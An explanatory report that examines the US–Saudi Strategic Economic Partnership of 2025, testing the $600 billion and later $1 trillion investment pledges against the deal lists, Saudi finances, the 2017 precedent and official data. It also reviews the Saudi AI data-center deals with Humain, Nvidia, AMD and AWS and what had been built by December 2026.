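# The US–Saudi Strategic Economic Partnership and its $600 billion investment pledge

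## What did the two governments agree in 2025?

President Donald Trump and Saudi Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman signed the US–Saudi Strategic Economic Partnership, a framework for economic cooperation, in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. The same day, the White House announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. The crown prince raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Alongside these pledges, the two governments and dozens of companies announced arms sales, aircraft orders, mining and nuclear cooperation, and artificial intelligence deals.

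Saudi Arabia wanted technology and foreign capital, which it needs for Vision 2030, the crown prince's program to make the kingdom less dependent on oil. The Saudi news site Ajel reported that an investment forum in Riyadh on the day of the signing drew more than 2,000 officials and investors, and that the hosts showed them projects in new cities, logistics, advanced technology and renewable energy. AI also matters to the program because the crown prince, speaking in Washington in November, said he expects the kingdom to run short of workers and wants computing power to take over some of the jobs.

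Trump wanted investment, jobs and export orders. In the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Crown Prince Muhammad bin Salman* (2025), he thanks his host for buying American planes and credits the visit with "probably" 2 million US jobs, without explaining the number. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the broader aim was to make the United States the world's leading investment destination, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Unveil Plans to Deepen Economic and Strategic Ties* (2025).

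The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, handles much of the Saudi side of the business and invests state money at home and abroad. PIF announced Humain, a state-backed AI company, one day before Trump landed in Riyadh, as Fitzgerald noted in *Saudi Crown Prince says $1tn US investment pledge fits kingdom's business strategy*. DataVolt, a Saudi data-center company, plans to invest $20 billion in the United States.

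### How the $600 billion figure came about

The $600 billion figure predates the partnership. At the start of his second term in January 2025, Trump asked for $500 billion in return for making Riyadh his first foreign trip, according to Semafor's *Trump sets $1 trillion target for Saudi Arabia ties* (2025). On 22 January the crown prince phoned to congratulate him and said he was willing to expand "investments and trade" with the United States by $600 billion over the coming four years, as Bloomberg's *Saudi Crown Prince Makes $600 Billion Pledge to Trump* (2025) reported from the Saudi state news agency. The Saudi Gazette (2025) gave the same terms and added that the sum could grow.

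Accounts of the offer soon stopped mentioning trade. The Associated Press report *Saudi crown prince says kingdom intends to invest $600 billion in US* (Gambrell, 2025) described it as a wish to invest $600 billion over four years. Trump also spoke only of investing when he addressed the Davos meeting by video on 23 January. In the speech, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *Geo-Economics and Politics* (2025), he said he would ask the crown prince "to round it out to around $1 trillion". He then asked Saudi Arabia and OPEC, the oil exporters' group, to bring down the price of oil. This second request was in tension with the first, because the Saudi state gets most of its money from oil.

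Shortly before the signing on 13 May, Trump remarked that the $600 billion would become a trillion, and the crown prince replied, "We're working on that, sir." In its *Fact Sheet* that day, the White House announced a "$600-billion commitment to invest in the United States" and no longer gave a four-year deadline. But it was clearly still counting trade. It listed Saudi purchases of gas turbines and airliners, and American firms' building work inside Saudi Arabia, among the first deals under the commitment, and described the total as a set of commercial agreements.

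### What kind of document the partnership is

A pledge is a public statement of what a government or company intends to spend, and nobody can enforce it in court. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intent signed by two parties, but it usually creates no duty to spend money. A contract sets what one party must deliver and what the other must pay, and a party that breaks it can be sued for damages.

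Foreign direct investment is money put into lasting ownership or control of a business abroad. The term describes where money goes and does not indicate how firm a pledge is. A data center built by DataVolt in the United States would count, but a Saudi leasing company's purchase of Boeing jets would be a US export. Small shareholdings and government bonds do not count either, and for Saudi Arabia the gap between total and direct investment seems to be very large. In January 2025 the Saudi finance minister put the kingdom's existing American investments at over $770 billion, Semafor reported, while the White House put Saudi direct investment in the United States at $9.5 billion in 2023.

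The partnership is hard to characterize because so little of it is public. Trump and the crown prince signed the "Strategic Economic Partnership Document" between their two governments at Al-Yamamah Palace, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince and Trump ink Strategic Economic Partnership Document* (2025). The Saudi official who presided over the ceremony announced the title but gave no precise details of the contents, AFP's *Trump, Saudi crown prince sign 'strategic economic partnership'* reported. Neither government included the text in its announcement, and the White House fact sheet did not mention the document by name. Looking back on the visit, Ajel described the document only as opening "a new phase of joint action".

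There is more to go on in the papers that ministries and agencies exchanged or announced at the same ceremony. The Saudi outlet Amlak listed thirteen of them:

| Type of document | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Memoranda of understanding or cooperation (5) | energy; mining; police work with the FBI; judicial cooperation; infectious-disease research |
| Memoranda or letters of intent (3) | modernizing the armed forces; military health care; equipment and training for the National Guard |
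| Agreements and protocols (5) | customs; air transport; a small Saudi satellite on NASA's Artemis II flight; two projects with the Smithsonian museums |

Judging by their titles, eight of the thirteen are therefore statements of intent, and the five with firmer titles deal with matters like air cargo and museum research. None of the titles mentions a sum that anyone must invest. News reports from the day are consistent with this. Fox Business' *Trump signs 'strategic economic partnership' with Saudi Arabia* (2025) counted roughly a dozen memoranda of understanding and letters of intent under the partnership, and the caption of the Reuters photograph in *U.S. Trump, Saudi crown prince sign economic partnership agreement* (Abdallah, 2025) refers to a memorandum of understanding signing ceremony.

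The White House announced the arms package in more final terms than the documents support. It wrote that the two countries had "signed the largest defense sales agreement in history", but the Saudi list describes the document that the two defense ministries exchanged as a memorandum of intent. A few lines later in its own announcement, the White House referred to "the sales that we intend to complete".

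The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of binding international agreements and, since a 2022 amendment, of important non-binding ones, and to publish many of both. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a customs agreement with Saudi Arabia among the binding agreements the department has reported. This is very probably the customs paper of 13 May, which would mean that at least one document from the ceremony has legal force. However, that paper obliges the two customs services to help each other and does not cover investment. The reporting duty excludes non-binding papers concluded under the Defense Department's authority. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO, found that the State Department had reported nearly one-third of 311 agreements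 and instruments late.

Nothing either government has announced suggests that the partnership document contains a binding clause, though it may. Neither named a payer, a schedule or a penalty. On the available evidence, the partnership is a political framework, and any duty to spend has to come from the contracts that ministries and companies sign under it.

### The November raise

The crown prince came to the White House on 18 November 2025, his first visit to Washington since 2018. Trump opened the press session by thanking him for the $600 billion and joked that he would have to work on the crown prince to get $1 trillion. According to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2025) of the meeting, the crown prince then said, "we are going to increase that, that $600 billion to almost $1 trillion". He called the sum "real investment and real opportunity" and said that the agreements on technology,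 AI and materials to be signed that day "will create a lot of investment opportunities".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* for the visit gives a simpler account. It states that Saudi Arabia is raising its "investment commitments in the United States" to almost $1 trillion and that the money "will flow directly into American communities".

Michael Ratney, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, concluded in CSIS's *Saudi Arabia’s Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump* that Trump had come away with "a trillion-dollar soundbite". In his reading, the crown prince only put a value of almost $1 trillion, covering both investment and opportunity, on the papers the two sides were signing. Ratney pointed out that creating investment opportunities need not mean putting money into the US economy, and that the crown prince gave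 no time frame.

The transcript supports most of this, but the crown prince went further than Ratney's paraphrase and said he was increasing the $600 billion. Trump asked whether the $600 billion would now be $1 trillion, and the next word in the transcript is "Definitely". The transcript attributes that word to Trump, but it reads like the crown prince's reply.

The crown prince gave better evidence for Ratney's view a few minutes later, when a reporter asked whether the kingdom could keep up $1 trillion of investment with oil in the mid-$60s a barrel. He replied that Saudi Arabia would spend around $50 billion on semiconductors in the short term, and hundreds of billions in the long term, for its own needs at home. That is a purchase of American goods for use in Saudi Arabia. If he counts such orders toward the trillion, a good part of it was never going to be investment in the United States,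 and his January offer of "investments and trade" describes the pledge better than the White House's wording.

Ratney is right about the time frame. The four-year period given in January did not reappear, and Daily Sabah's *MBS, Trump tout trillion-dollar ambitions in key US-Saudi talks* (2025) also found neither details nor a timetable. Checking a promise of this size starts with an annual rate, which can't be calculated without a period. The next day, 19 November, the two leaders attended a US–Saudi investment forum at the Kennedy Center in Washington, where they applauded $270 billion in agreements and sales between companies. Trump asked at the forum, "Could you make it $1.5 trillion?"

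### What each government took home

During the November visit the two governments also signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, a framework on critical minerals, a memorandum of understanding on AI that opened the way for Saudi Arabia to obtain American chips, and a declaration that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, and Saudi Arabia agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks. The defense agreement appeared to fall short of the NATO-style treaty the Saudis had first sought (Reuters, *Factbox-US secures $1 trillion Saudi spending commitments spanning nuclear energy to F-35s*, 2025).

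Several of these steps have since led to firmer commitments. Trump formally made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally on 13 January 2026, in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026). The status eases defense trade and gives access to surplus US equipment, among other benefits listed in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*. The two energy ministers signed the nuclear agreement itself in July 2026, and the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced that it would go to Congress for review. A day later, however, Trump sought to link approval to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have normalized relations with Israel, according to Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia still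 views the US as its main strategic partner* (2026).

Ratney judged the Saudis the net winners of the November visit. They secured a deal on chips, the defense agreement, the new ally status and an offer of F-35s. The crown prince would otherwise have sought much of this as part of a deal to recognize Israel. He still wanted a credible path to a Palestinian state before recognizing Israel. The only major thing he failed to get was a mutual defense treaty, which would need the Senate's consent.

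Ratney thought the United States had gained a customer with capital, cheap energy and land for some of its most valuable chips, and perhaps a buyer for the F-35, but he had doubts about both gains. Part of the case for selling chips to Saudi Arabia was to keep the kingdom from turning to Chinese suppliers, but within weeks the Trump administration had offered advanced chips to China as well. The F-35 announcement had already sent Iran a message at no cost to Riyadh, and the Saudis might never order the jets.

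He gives less weight to what the US military obtained. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the defense agreement expands American military access rights and formalizes a Saudi contribution to costs. The Council also mentioned vague Saudi assurances on oil production. The access and cost-sharing are concrete benefits for Washington that do not depend on whether the trillion dollars arrives.

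## What is in the $600 billion, and can Saudi Arabia pay it?

The White House fact sheet of 13 May 2025 gives dollar amounts for ten items. In billions of dollars, they add up as follows:

20 + 80 + 2 + 14.2 + 4.8 + 5.8 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 142 = 282.8

Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* gives the same total. The remaining $317.2 billion of the pledge has no items behind it. Since the White House presented the whole sum as a commitment to invest in the United States, it helps to sort the ten items by where the money goes:

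| Direction | Items ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi purchases from US firms | arms (142); GE Vernova gas turbines and energy equipment (14.2); Boeing airliners (4.8); American engineering work on Saudi building projects (2) | 163 |
| Technology spending "in both countries" | Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber together (80) | 80 |
| Investment aimed at the United States | DataVolt data centers and energy infrastructure (20); Shamekh IV Solutions, medical fluids (5.8); an energy fund (5); an aerospace and defense fund (5); a sports fund (4) | 39.8 |

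More than half of the listed money would therefore buy American weapons, machines and services, which makes it export revenue and not direct investment.

The $39.8 billion is an upper limit, because the three funds have only "a strong emphasis on U.S. deployment" and Shamekh's $5.8 billion includes a plant in Michigan but may cover other things too. DataVolt appears in two lines, once alone with $20 billion and once among the six companies that share the $80 billion. If the $20 billion is part of the $80 billion, the list includes it twice and the true total is $262.8 billion. Some of the $80 billion will go to Saudi Arabia, and some is probably American money, since five of the six companies are American.

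A few of the contracts also predated the visit. The engineering company Jacobs had announced its part in the new Riyadh airport the previous August, and its competitor AECOM had already won work on Qiddiya City, an entertainment complex, according to the news report *Trump Cites $600 Billion in Saudi Deals, but Real Figure Appears Lower*.

The $142 billion arms package makes up half of the list. In *US-Saudi $142 Billion Defense Deal Sparks Questions, Few Answers* (2025), Bruce Riedel, a former US intelligence official at the Brookings Institution, put the Saudi defense budget for 2025 at $78 billion and said of the package that "the numbers don't add up". His objection depends on the delivery period, which nobody announced. Over ten years, the package would take about 18% of a budget that size each year, which is a lot but not absurd.

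The White House explains the missing half by saying that the list shows "just a few" of the deals and that the full package exceeds $600 billion. When Axios asked for a breakdown, the White House gave none and repeated the headline number. Axios suggested that the unlisted deals may include Nvidia's sale of chips to Saudi Arabia, which is plausible, and the list surely isn't complete. But to reach $600 billion, the unlisted deals would have to be worth more than all the listed ones together, and it would be odd for a government to leave the larger part of its success off the list.

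### Competing totals

The participants gave different totals on the day of the investment forum in Riyadh. The White House said $600 billion. A few hours later, Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive*, both leaders spoke of $1 trillion at the forum, while signs in the hall showed a little over $300 billion in deals.

The figure on the signs fits the later Saudi count. EnterpriseAM's *US-Saudi Investment Forum pushes forward USD 267 bn in new agreements* (2025) reports $307 billion in agreements from the Riyadh visit and $267 billion from the Washington forum in November. The total, $574 billion, is close to the original pledge only because it counts agreements of every kind. Reuters reported that the November agreements, which Trump put at $270 billion, included Humain's planned purchase of 600,000 Nvidia chips.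 Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says $270 Billion in Deals Being Signed at US-Saudi Forum* (2025) noted that no full list was immediately available.

### Can the kingdom afford it?

The most useful test of the larger figure comes from Callen, in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective*. Tim Callen, a visiting fellow at the research institute AGSI, set $1 trillion beside the main Saudi accounts as they stood in late 2025. It equals:

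- about 80% of the kingdom's yearly economic output, or GDP ($1.23 trillion)
- almost five times its yearly oil exports ($210 billion)
- about two-thirds of all the foreign assets it holds ($1.6 trillion)
- more than twice the central bank's foreign reserves ($450 billion)
- roughly everything PIF manages
- about 40 times what the United States sells to Saudi Arabia in a year, in goods and services ($26 billion)

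Callen concluded that the commitment would be "extremely difficult to achieve", even over a number of years. Some of these comparisons set a total that could stretch over many years against a single year's income, so the result depends heavily on the period, which only the January 2025 offer set, at four years. Using Callen's figures for GDP and oil exports, the yearly burden under different assumptions would be:

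| Pledge and period | Per year | Share of GDP | Share of oil exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion over 4 years | $150 billion | 12% | 71% |
| $1 trillion over 4 years | $250 billion | 20% | 119% |
| $1 trillion over 10 years | $100 billion | 8% | 48% |
| $1 trillion over 20 years | $50 billion | 4% | 24% |

Investing $1 trillion over four years would take more than all of the kingdom's oil export revenue, which also has to pay for imports and much of the state budget. Spreading the investment over ten years would still take almost half of that revenue.

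Saudi Arabia also had no surplus to draw on. Callen noted that both the state budget and the current account, which records trade and income flows with the rest of the world, were in deficit. New commitments would therefore have to come from selling assets or borrowing. Dlouhy and colleagues cited a Bloomberg Economics estimate that the kingdom needed oil at $96 a barrel or more to balance its budget, when the price was around $62.

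Saudi Arabia needs capital at home, so other investors have to replace any money it sends to the United States. The crown prince's development projects may cost close to $2 trillion, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Dlouhy and colleagues also cited. The kingdom wants to attract $100 billion of foreign direct investment a year by 2030, but it attracted $20.7 billion in 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Eyes $1 Trillion in Investment Opportunities as Non-Oil Revenues Triple* (November 2026) put investment opportunities inside the kingdom at $1 trillion over the next eight to ten years.

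Callen also gives some reasons to think Saudi Arabia can pay. Its public debt is relatively low, so investors are still keen to lend to it, and PIF has attractive assets to sell. But he adds that demand for Saudi bonds has limits and that the weak Saudi stock market could make asset sales harder.

The easiest way to reach $600 billion, however, is to count ordinary trade. At the recent rate of $26 billion a year, American exports to Saudi Arabia would total $104 billion over four years and $520 billion over twenty, without any new deal. If this trade counts, the kingdom could honor a pledge of "investments and trade" with no deadline mostly by continuing to buy American goods at the current rate. The pledge would then be affordable, but it would add little to what would have happened anyway.

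If the pledge means direct investment, as the White House's wording implies, $600 billion is 63 times the total that Saudi Arabia had accumulated in the United States by 2023, which the White House put at $9.5 billion. Japan, the largest foreign direct investor in the United States, held $827.1 billion at the end of 2025, counting by ultimate owner, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026). An investment of $1 trillion would put Saudi Arabia ahead of Japan.

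### What happened to the 2017 pledge

Trump made a similar announcement in 2017, of a $110 billion arms package that he later described as part of $450 billion in planned Saudi investments. The May 2025 fact sheet cites the 2017 announcement as a success to build on.

When NPR (2017) asked the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, for a list of the deals, he replied "working on it". Over the phone, an official eventually read out a partial list that totaled $83 billion. The State Department told NPR that US companies and the Saudi government had exchanged at least 30 commercial memoranda of understanding. ABC News found that only about $25 billion of the $110 billion arms package was in the pipeline. Riedel, who made a similar objection in 2025, wrote for Brookings at the time that the deal consisted of letters of interest or intent and contained no contracts. He told ABC it was a "wish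 list". In November 2018 Trump cited the $450 billion to explain why he was standing by Saudi Arabia after the murder of a US-based Saudi journalist. AP's *Trump's case for Saudi solidarity* (2018) judged that he had vastly inflated the value of the planned investments.

These checks came too early to show how much of the 2017 package eventually arrived, because large arms orders take years. Later figures suggest that the civilian part fell well short. PIF invested $85 billion in Europe and North America between 2016 and the autumn of 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. PIF and its companies have also bought $65 billion of American goods and services since 2017, by the fund's own count in Riyadh Daily's *PIF and US EXIM sign MoU for up to $15 billion*. Even if the entire $85 billion had gone to the United States, the total would be $150 billion, a third of the $450 billion. That total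 excludes arms and purchases by other Saudi buyers, but PIF is the kingdom's main investor abroad, and the precedent is a good reason to discount the new figure heavily.

### The Iran war and PIF's new strategy

The kingdom's finances came under new strain at the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran struck targets across the Gulf, including one of Saudi Arabia's largest oil refineries, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped.

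The war raised oil prices, but it also made it harder for Saudi Arabia to ship its oil and forced the kingdom to spend more on defense and repairs. Callen attributed a large budget deficit in the first quarter of 2026 to a surge in spending, and expected higher oil revenue to limit the deficit for the full year. Steptoe was more pessimistic, noting that the Saudi finance ministry expects more lean years despite the higher wartime prices.

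Dawn's *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026) carried a Financial Times report, from a week into the war, in which a Gulf official said that several states were reviewing their investment commitments abroad. They were also checking whether they could invoke force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its duties because of events beyond its control. Three of the four big Gulf economies had discussed the strain together, but the official would not name them and called the review a precaution. Saudi Arabia may well be one of the three, though it does not need force majeure to slow spending that it has only pledged.

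PIF's change of strategy is better documented. The fund's board, which the crown prince chairs, approved a new five-year plan on 15 April 2026. Rebecca Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *Disappearing Gulf Capital* that PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, announced that month that international investments would fall from 30% to 20% of the total. She puts the fund's size at $925 billion. If the new share applies to the whole portfolio, PIF would hold about $185 billion outside Saudi Arabia at its present size, down from about $278 billion. Even if all $185 billion were in the United States, it would be less than a third of the $600 billion pledged.

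Al-Rumayyan said that PIF had begun to rethink its priorities before the war, and Patterson agrees that the shift looks more like a structural change than a reaction to it. Al-Rumayyan now separates "must-haves" from "good-to-haves". The cuts have also affected projects inside the kingdom. According to Steptoe, PIF has canceled billions of dollars in contracts for the Trojena mountain resort, and work on The Line, a planned linear city, has nearly stopped. American recipients have lost Saudi funding too. The Saudis withdrew a $200 million gift to New York's Metropolitan Opera and confirmed they would stop funding the LIV golf league after the 2026 season.

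Patterson argues that Gulf capital for the United States "will not dry up", because the Gulf economies run large and consistent current-account surpluses that they have to invest somewhere. This argument is weaker for Saudi Arabia than for its neighbors, since, according to Callen, the Saudi current account was already in deficit before the war. Saudi Arabia also has 37.8 million people, far more than any other Gulf monarchy, and has to put more of its money into companies that employ them.

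### The Electronic Arts buyout

The largest Saudi investment completed since the pledge is the purchase of Electronic Arts (EA), the video game company behind *The Sims* and a long series of sports games. PIF and the American investment firms Silver Lake and Affinity Partners closed the deal on 4 August 2026. It valued EA at about $55 billion, and the buyers financed it partly with $18.5 billion of debt, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Investor Consortium on Close of $55 Billion Acquisition of EA* (2026). PIF now owns 93.4% of EA, according to mobilegamer.biz's *EA’s $55bn sale to Saudi-led consortium is officially complete*.

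Patterson puts PIF's part of the purchase at nearly $29 billion, three times the White House's figure for all Saudi direct investment in the United States in 2023. PIF completed the deal during a budget squeeze, which shows that the kingdom can still make a very large American investment when it wants to.

The EA buyout differs from the investments on the May list, though. The buyers paid EA's existing shareholders $210 a share for a company that was already running, so the purchase itself built no plant or data center. Part of PIF's holding also predates the pledge. The fund already owned 9.9% of EA and carried that stake into the new ownership, according to TheWrap's *Electronic Arts Goes Private as $55 Billion Buyout Closes*. The partners say they will invest heavily in EA's growth, which would add new money.

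The deal also raises a question about conflicts of interest, because Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, founded and runs Affinity Partners. Steptoe describes Kushner as the president's personal envoy and credits him with arranging the buyout. He therefore represents the president abroad while his firm invests alongside a fund that the Saudi crown prince chairs. Steptoe also says PIF has backed the media company Paramount Skydance's acquisitions, which the Trump administration has supported publicly and through regulatory approvals. Steptoe warns that such investments could politicize PIF's activities and draw scrutiny from Congress.

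Two facts count against the more suspicious reading. Affinity holds only 1.1% of EA, and EA's other shareholders had their own reason to accept, a price 25% above the earlier market value. Electronic Arts' *EA Announces Completion of Acquisition by PIF, Silver Lake, and Affinity Partners* (2026) records that they approved the sale in December 2025. This suggests that the sellers got a fair price, but it doesn't settle whether a government that makes decisions on arms, chips and mergers treats Saudi Arabia more favorably because people close to the president do business with its fund. Nothing in the terms of the EA deal shows that this has happened, but the arrangement gives critics reasonable grounds to ask.

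### What official figures show so far

US statistics on direct investment lag too much to test the pledge. SelectUSA (2026), the Commerce Department's investment-promotion program, put total Saudi direct investment in the United States at $16.3 billion for 2024, counted by ultimate owner and based on Bureau of Economic Analysis data available in February 2026. The bureau has since revised its 2024 total for all countries down by about 2%. The EA purchase closed in August 2026 and will first appear in the release due in July 2027.

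The Treasury's more recent figures on securities show no surge. Saudi investors held $344.9 billion of long-term US securities in January 2025, when the crown prince first offered $600 billion, and $343.4 billion in May 2026, according to FRED's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of All U.S. Long-Term Securities* (2026). These are market values, so they change with prices as well as purchases.

Saudi holdings of US government debt rose from $130.5 billion in June 2025 to a peak of $160.4 billion in February 2026, then fell by about $20 billion over the first two months of the war, according to the US Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*. By September 2026 they were $135.9 billion, slightly more than a year earlier, according to Arab News' *Saudi and UAE holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* (2026). The Treasury cautions that it may not trace securities in overseas accounts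 to their real owners, so Saudi investors could own more than these tables show.

Trade has barely moved. US exports to the kingdom rose by about $1 billion, or 7.3%, to $14.1 billion in 2025, while total trade slipped, according to Arab News' *Saudi-US business council urges practical steps on trade ties* (2026). Orders for aircraft, turbines and arms take years to deliver, so one year's exports are a poor guide to the final result.

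The US government may finance some of the purchases. On 24 July 2026 PIF signed a memorandum of understanding with the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government agency that finances American exports. The memorandum provides for up to $15 billion in long-term credit for companies in PIF's portfolio to buy American goods and services, according to Arab News' *PIF signs $15bn financing deal with US EXIM to support strategic projects* (2026). If the two governments count these purchases toward the pledge, American credit would initially fund part of the Saudi investment, though the Saudi companies would have to repay it.

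Neither government appears to have published a tally of how much of the pledge the kingdom has delivered. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US discuss turning investment opportunities into projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Saudi investment minister, Fahad Al-Saif, was still discussing with the US-Saudi Business Council how to do that. The progress it reports is a rise in US investment licenses in Saudi Arabia, from 371 in 2025 to about 530 in 2026. Those licenses track American business going into the kingdom, whereas the pledge is for Saudi investment in the United States.

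## What are the AI and data-center deals, and what has been built?

Under most of the AI deals announced alongside the pledge, companies would build data centers in Saudi Arabia with American equipment. The deals bring orders to US companies, but few would put Saudi money into the United States. The announced plans total hundreds of thousands of chips and several gigawatts of capacity, but by December 2026 the companies had started or scheduled only a small part of that.

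### Humain

Humain is the Saudi partner in most of the deals. PIF launched the company and still owns 51% of it. Aramco, the state oil company, has acquired the other 49%, as the two owners announced on 1 November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco, so the deal did not bring in a private owner.

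Humain builds data centers, rents out computing power, develops AI models and sells applications to businesses. Its models include ALLaM, which works in Arabic. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists other products such as Humain Chat and Horizon computers. The company wants to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI, which in practice means running AI in Saudi data centers for customers abroad.

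Companies usually measure a data center's capacity by the electric power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). In September 2026, Humain planned to have 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Two months later, the announcement of the Aramco purchase gave a 2030 target of 3 GW but did not explain the increase. Aramco's computing assets may account for some of it.

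### The deals one by one

| Company | Announced | Size | Location | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2025 | up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips | Saudi Arabia | Humain | plan |
| Nvidia | November 2025 | up to 600,000 chips over three years | both countries | Humain | plan |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Saudi Arabia | undisclosed | most of it awaits final agreements |
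| AMD | May 2025 | 500 MW, up to $10 billion | both countries | AMD and Humain, split undisclosed | plan |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), cloud region | March 2024 | $5.3 billion | Saudi Arabia | Amazon | due to open in December 2026 |
| AWS, AI Zone with Humain | May 2025 | $5 billion or more | Riyadh | AWS and Humain, split undisclosed | up to 50 MW due by 2028 |
| xAI | November 2025 | 500 MW | Saudi Arabia | undisclosed | no known construction |
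| DataVolt | May 2025 | $20 billion | United States | DataVolt | no known construction |

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has the biggest role. Its chips, called GPUs, train and run AI models. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes how the plans grew from a first supercomputer with 18,000 GPUs to a possible 600,000. The larger plan covers sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States and gives no split between them, although some accounts treat the 600,000 as a Saudi order. Its wording, "up to" 600,000 GPUs "or AI infrastructure technologies", also leaves Humain free to buy far fewer.

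AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed in May 2025 to deploy 500 MW of computing capacity with Humain over five years. In August 2026 Humain expanded its work with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has two Saudi projects that people often confuse. One is an AWS region, a group of data centers that provides ordinary cloud services such as storage and computing to businesses and government. It is not part of the partnership, because Amazon announced it in March 2024, more than a year before Trump's visit, and is paying the $5.3 billion cost itself. The other is the "AI Zone", a Riyadh facility for training and running AI models that AWS and Humain announced in May 2025. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone* gives a figure of $5 billion or more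 for the AI Zone and lists the region separately.

The same confusion appears in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, which describes the $5.3 billion as money for "an AI hub in Riyadh". In September 2026 an AWS manager told the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah that the company's capital investment in the kingdom exceeds $10.3 billion, including $5.3 billion for the cloud region. The $10.3 billion is the sum of the two projects, so AWS seems to count all of the AI Zone's $5 billion as its own investment.

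The size of the AI Zone is less clear. In November 2025, AWS and Humain planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips there, a mix of Nvidia's GB300 and Amazon's Trainium, according to *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026). At the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh in 2026, Amazon announced up to 50 MW of capacity by 2028. That is a third of a kilowatt for each of 150,000 chips, about a tenth of what Humain's October plan allows per Nvidia chip. Trainium chips may need less power, but probably not little enough to explain the difference. Either the 50 MW is a first phase or the plan has shrunk.

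Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia in November 2025, but neither appears to have announced a start of construction.

DataVolt's $20 billion plan is the only deal in the table that is entirely for the United States. The company does not appear to have started building there, though it is building in Saudi Arabia with Humain. The United States would also get whatever share of the Nvidia and AMD equipment Humain installs at American sites. Amazon's projects, by contrast, are an American company's investments in Saudi Arabia.

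Humain also plans a $10 billion venture capital fund that could buy stakes in American startups. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the fund could be larger and could launch by the end of 2026. Hancock reports that the fund will invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the kingdom. The fund is therefore partly a way to find customers for Humain.

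### What exists by December 2026

Neither Humain nor Nvidia appears to have published a count of Nvidia chips running in Saudi Arabia. The best evidence is the October 2026 expansion, which has two phases:

- **14 MW of Blackwell Ultra chips**, about 6,000 GPUs, with installation due to begin in the last quarter of 2026.
- **70 MW of Vera Rubin chips**, about 21,000 GPUs of the next generation, due in the summer of 2027. An unnamed US customer would get 50 MW of this, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported, and Humain's own cloud service would get 20 MW.

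The 70 MW phase of the 84 MW expansion still depends on final agreements, so at most 14 MW, or a sixth of the total, looks firm. Humain did not publish a price or say whether the expansion counts toward its earlier targets. If it does, the 27,000 GPUs would be 4.5% of the 600,000 targeted.

Humain planned to start installing Blackwell Ultra GPUs only in late 2026. The first 18,000 GPUs belong to that generation, which suggests that few of them were in place by October, though the late-2026 date may refer only to the new order.

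The kingdom does have another kind of American AI chip. An Aramco data center holds 19,000 chips from the US company Groq, which run trained models but are not meant for training them. Aramco planned to move the data center and other assets into Humain, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. The data center did not result from the partnership, because it was there before the partnership began.

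Humain and DataVolt have begun building a data center at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, and expect the first 100 MW to be available in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October 2026 Humain also asked for bids to build a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, with an option to expand it to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates that the contract is worth $1 billion.

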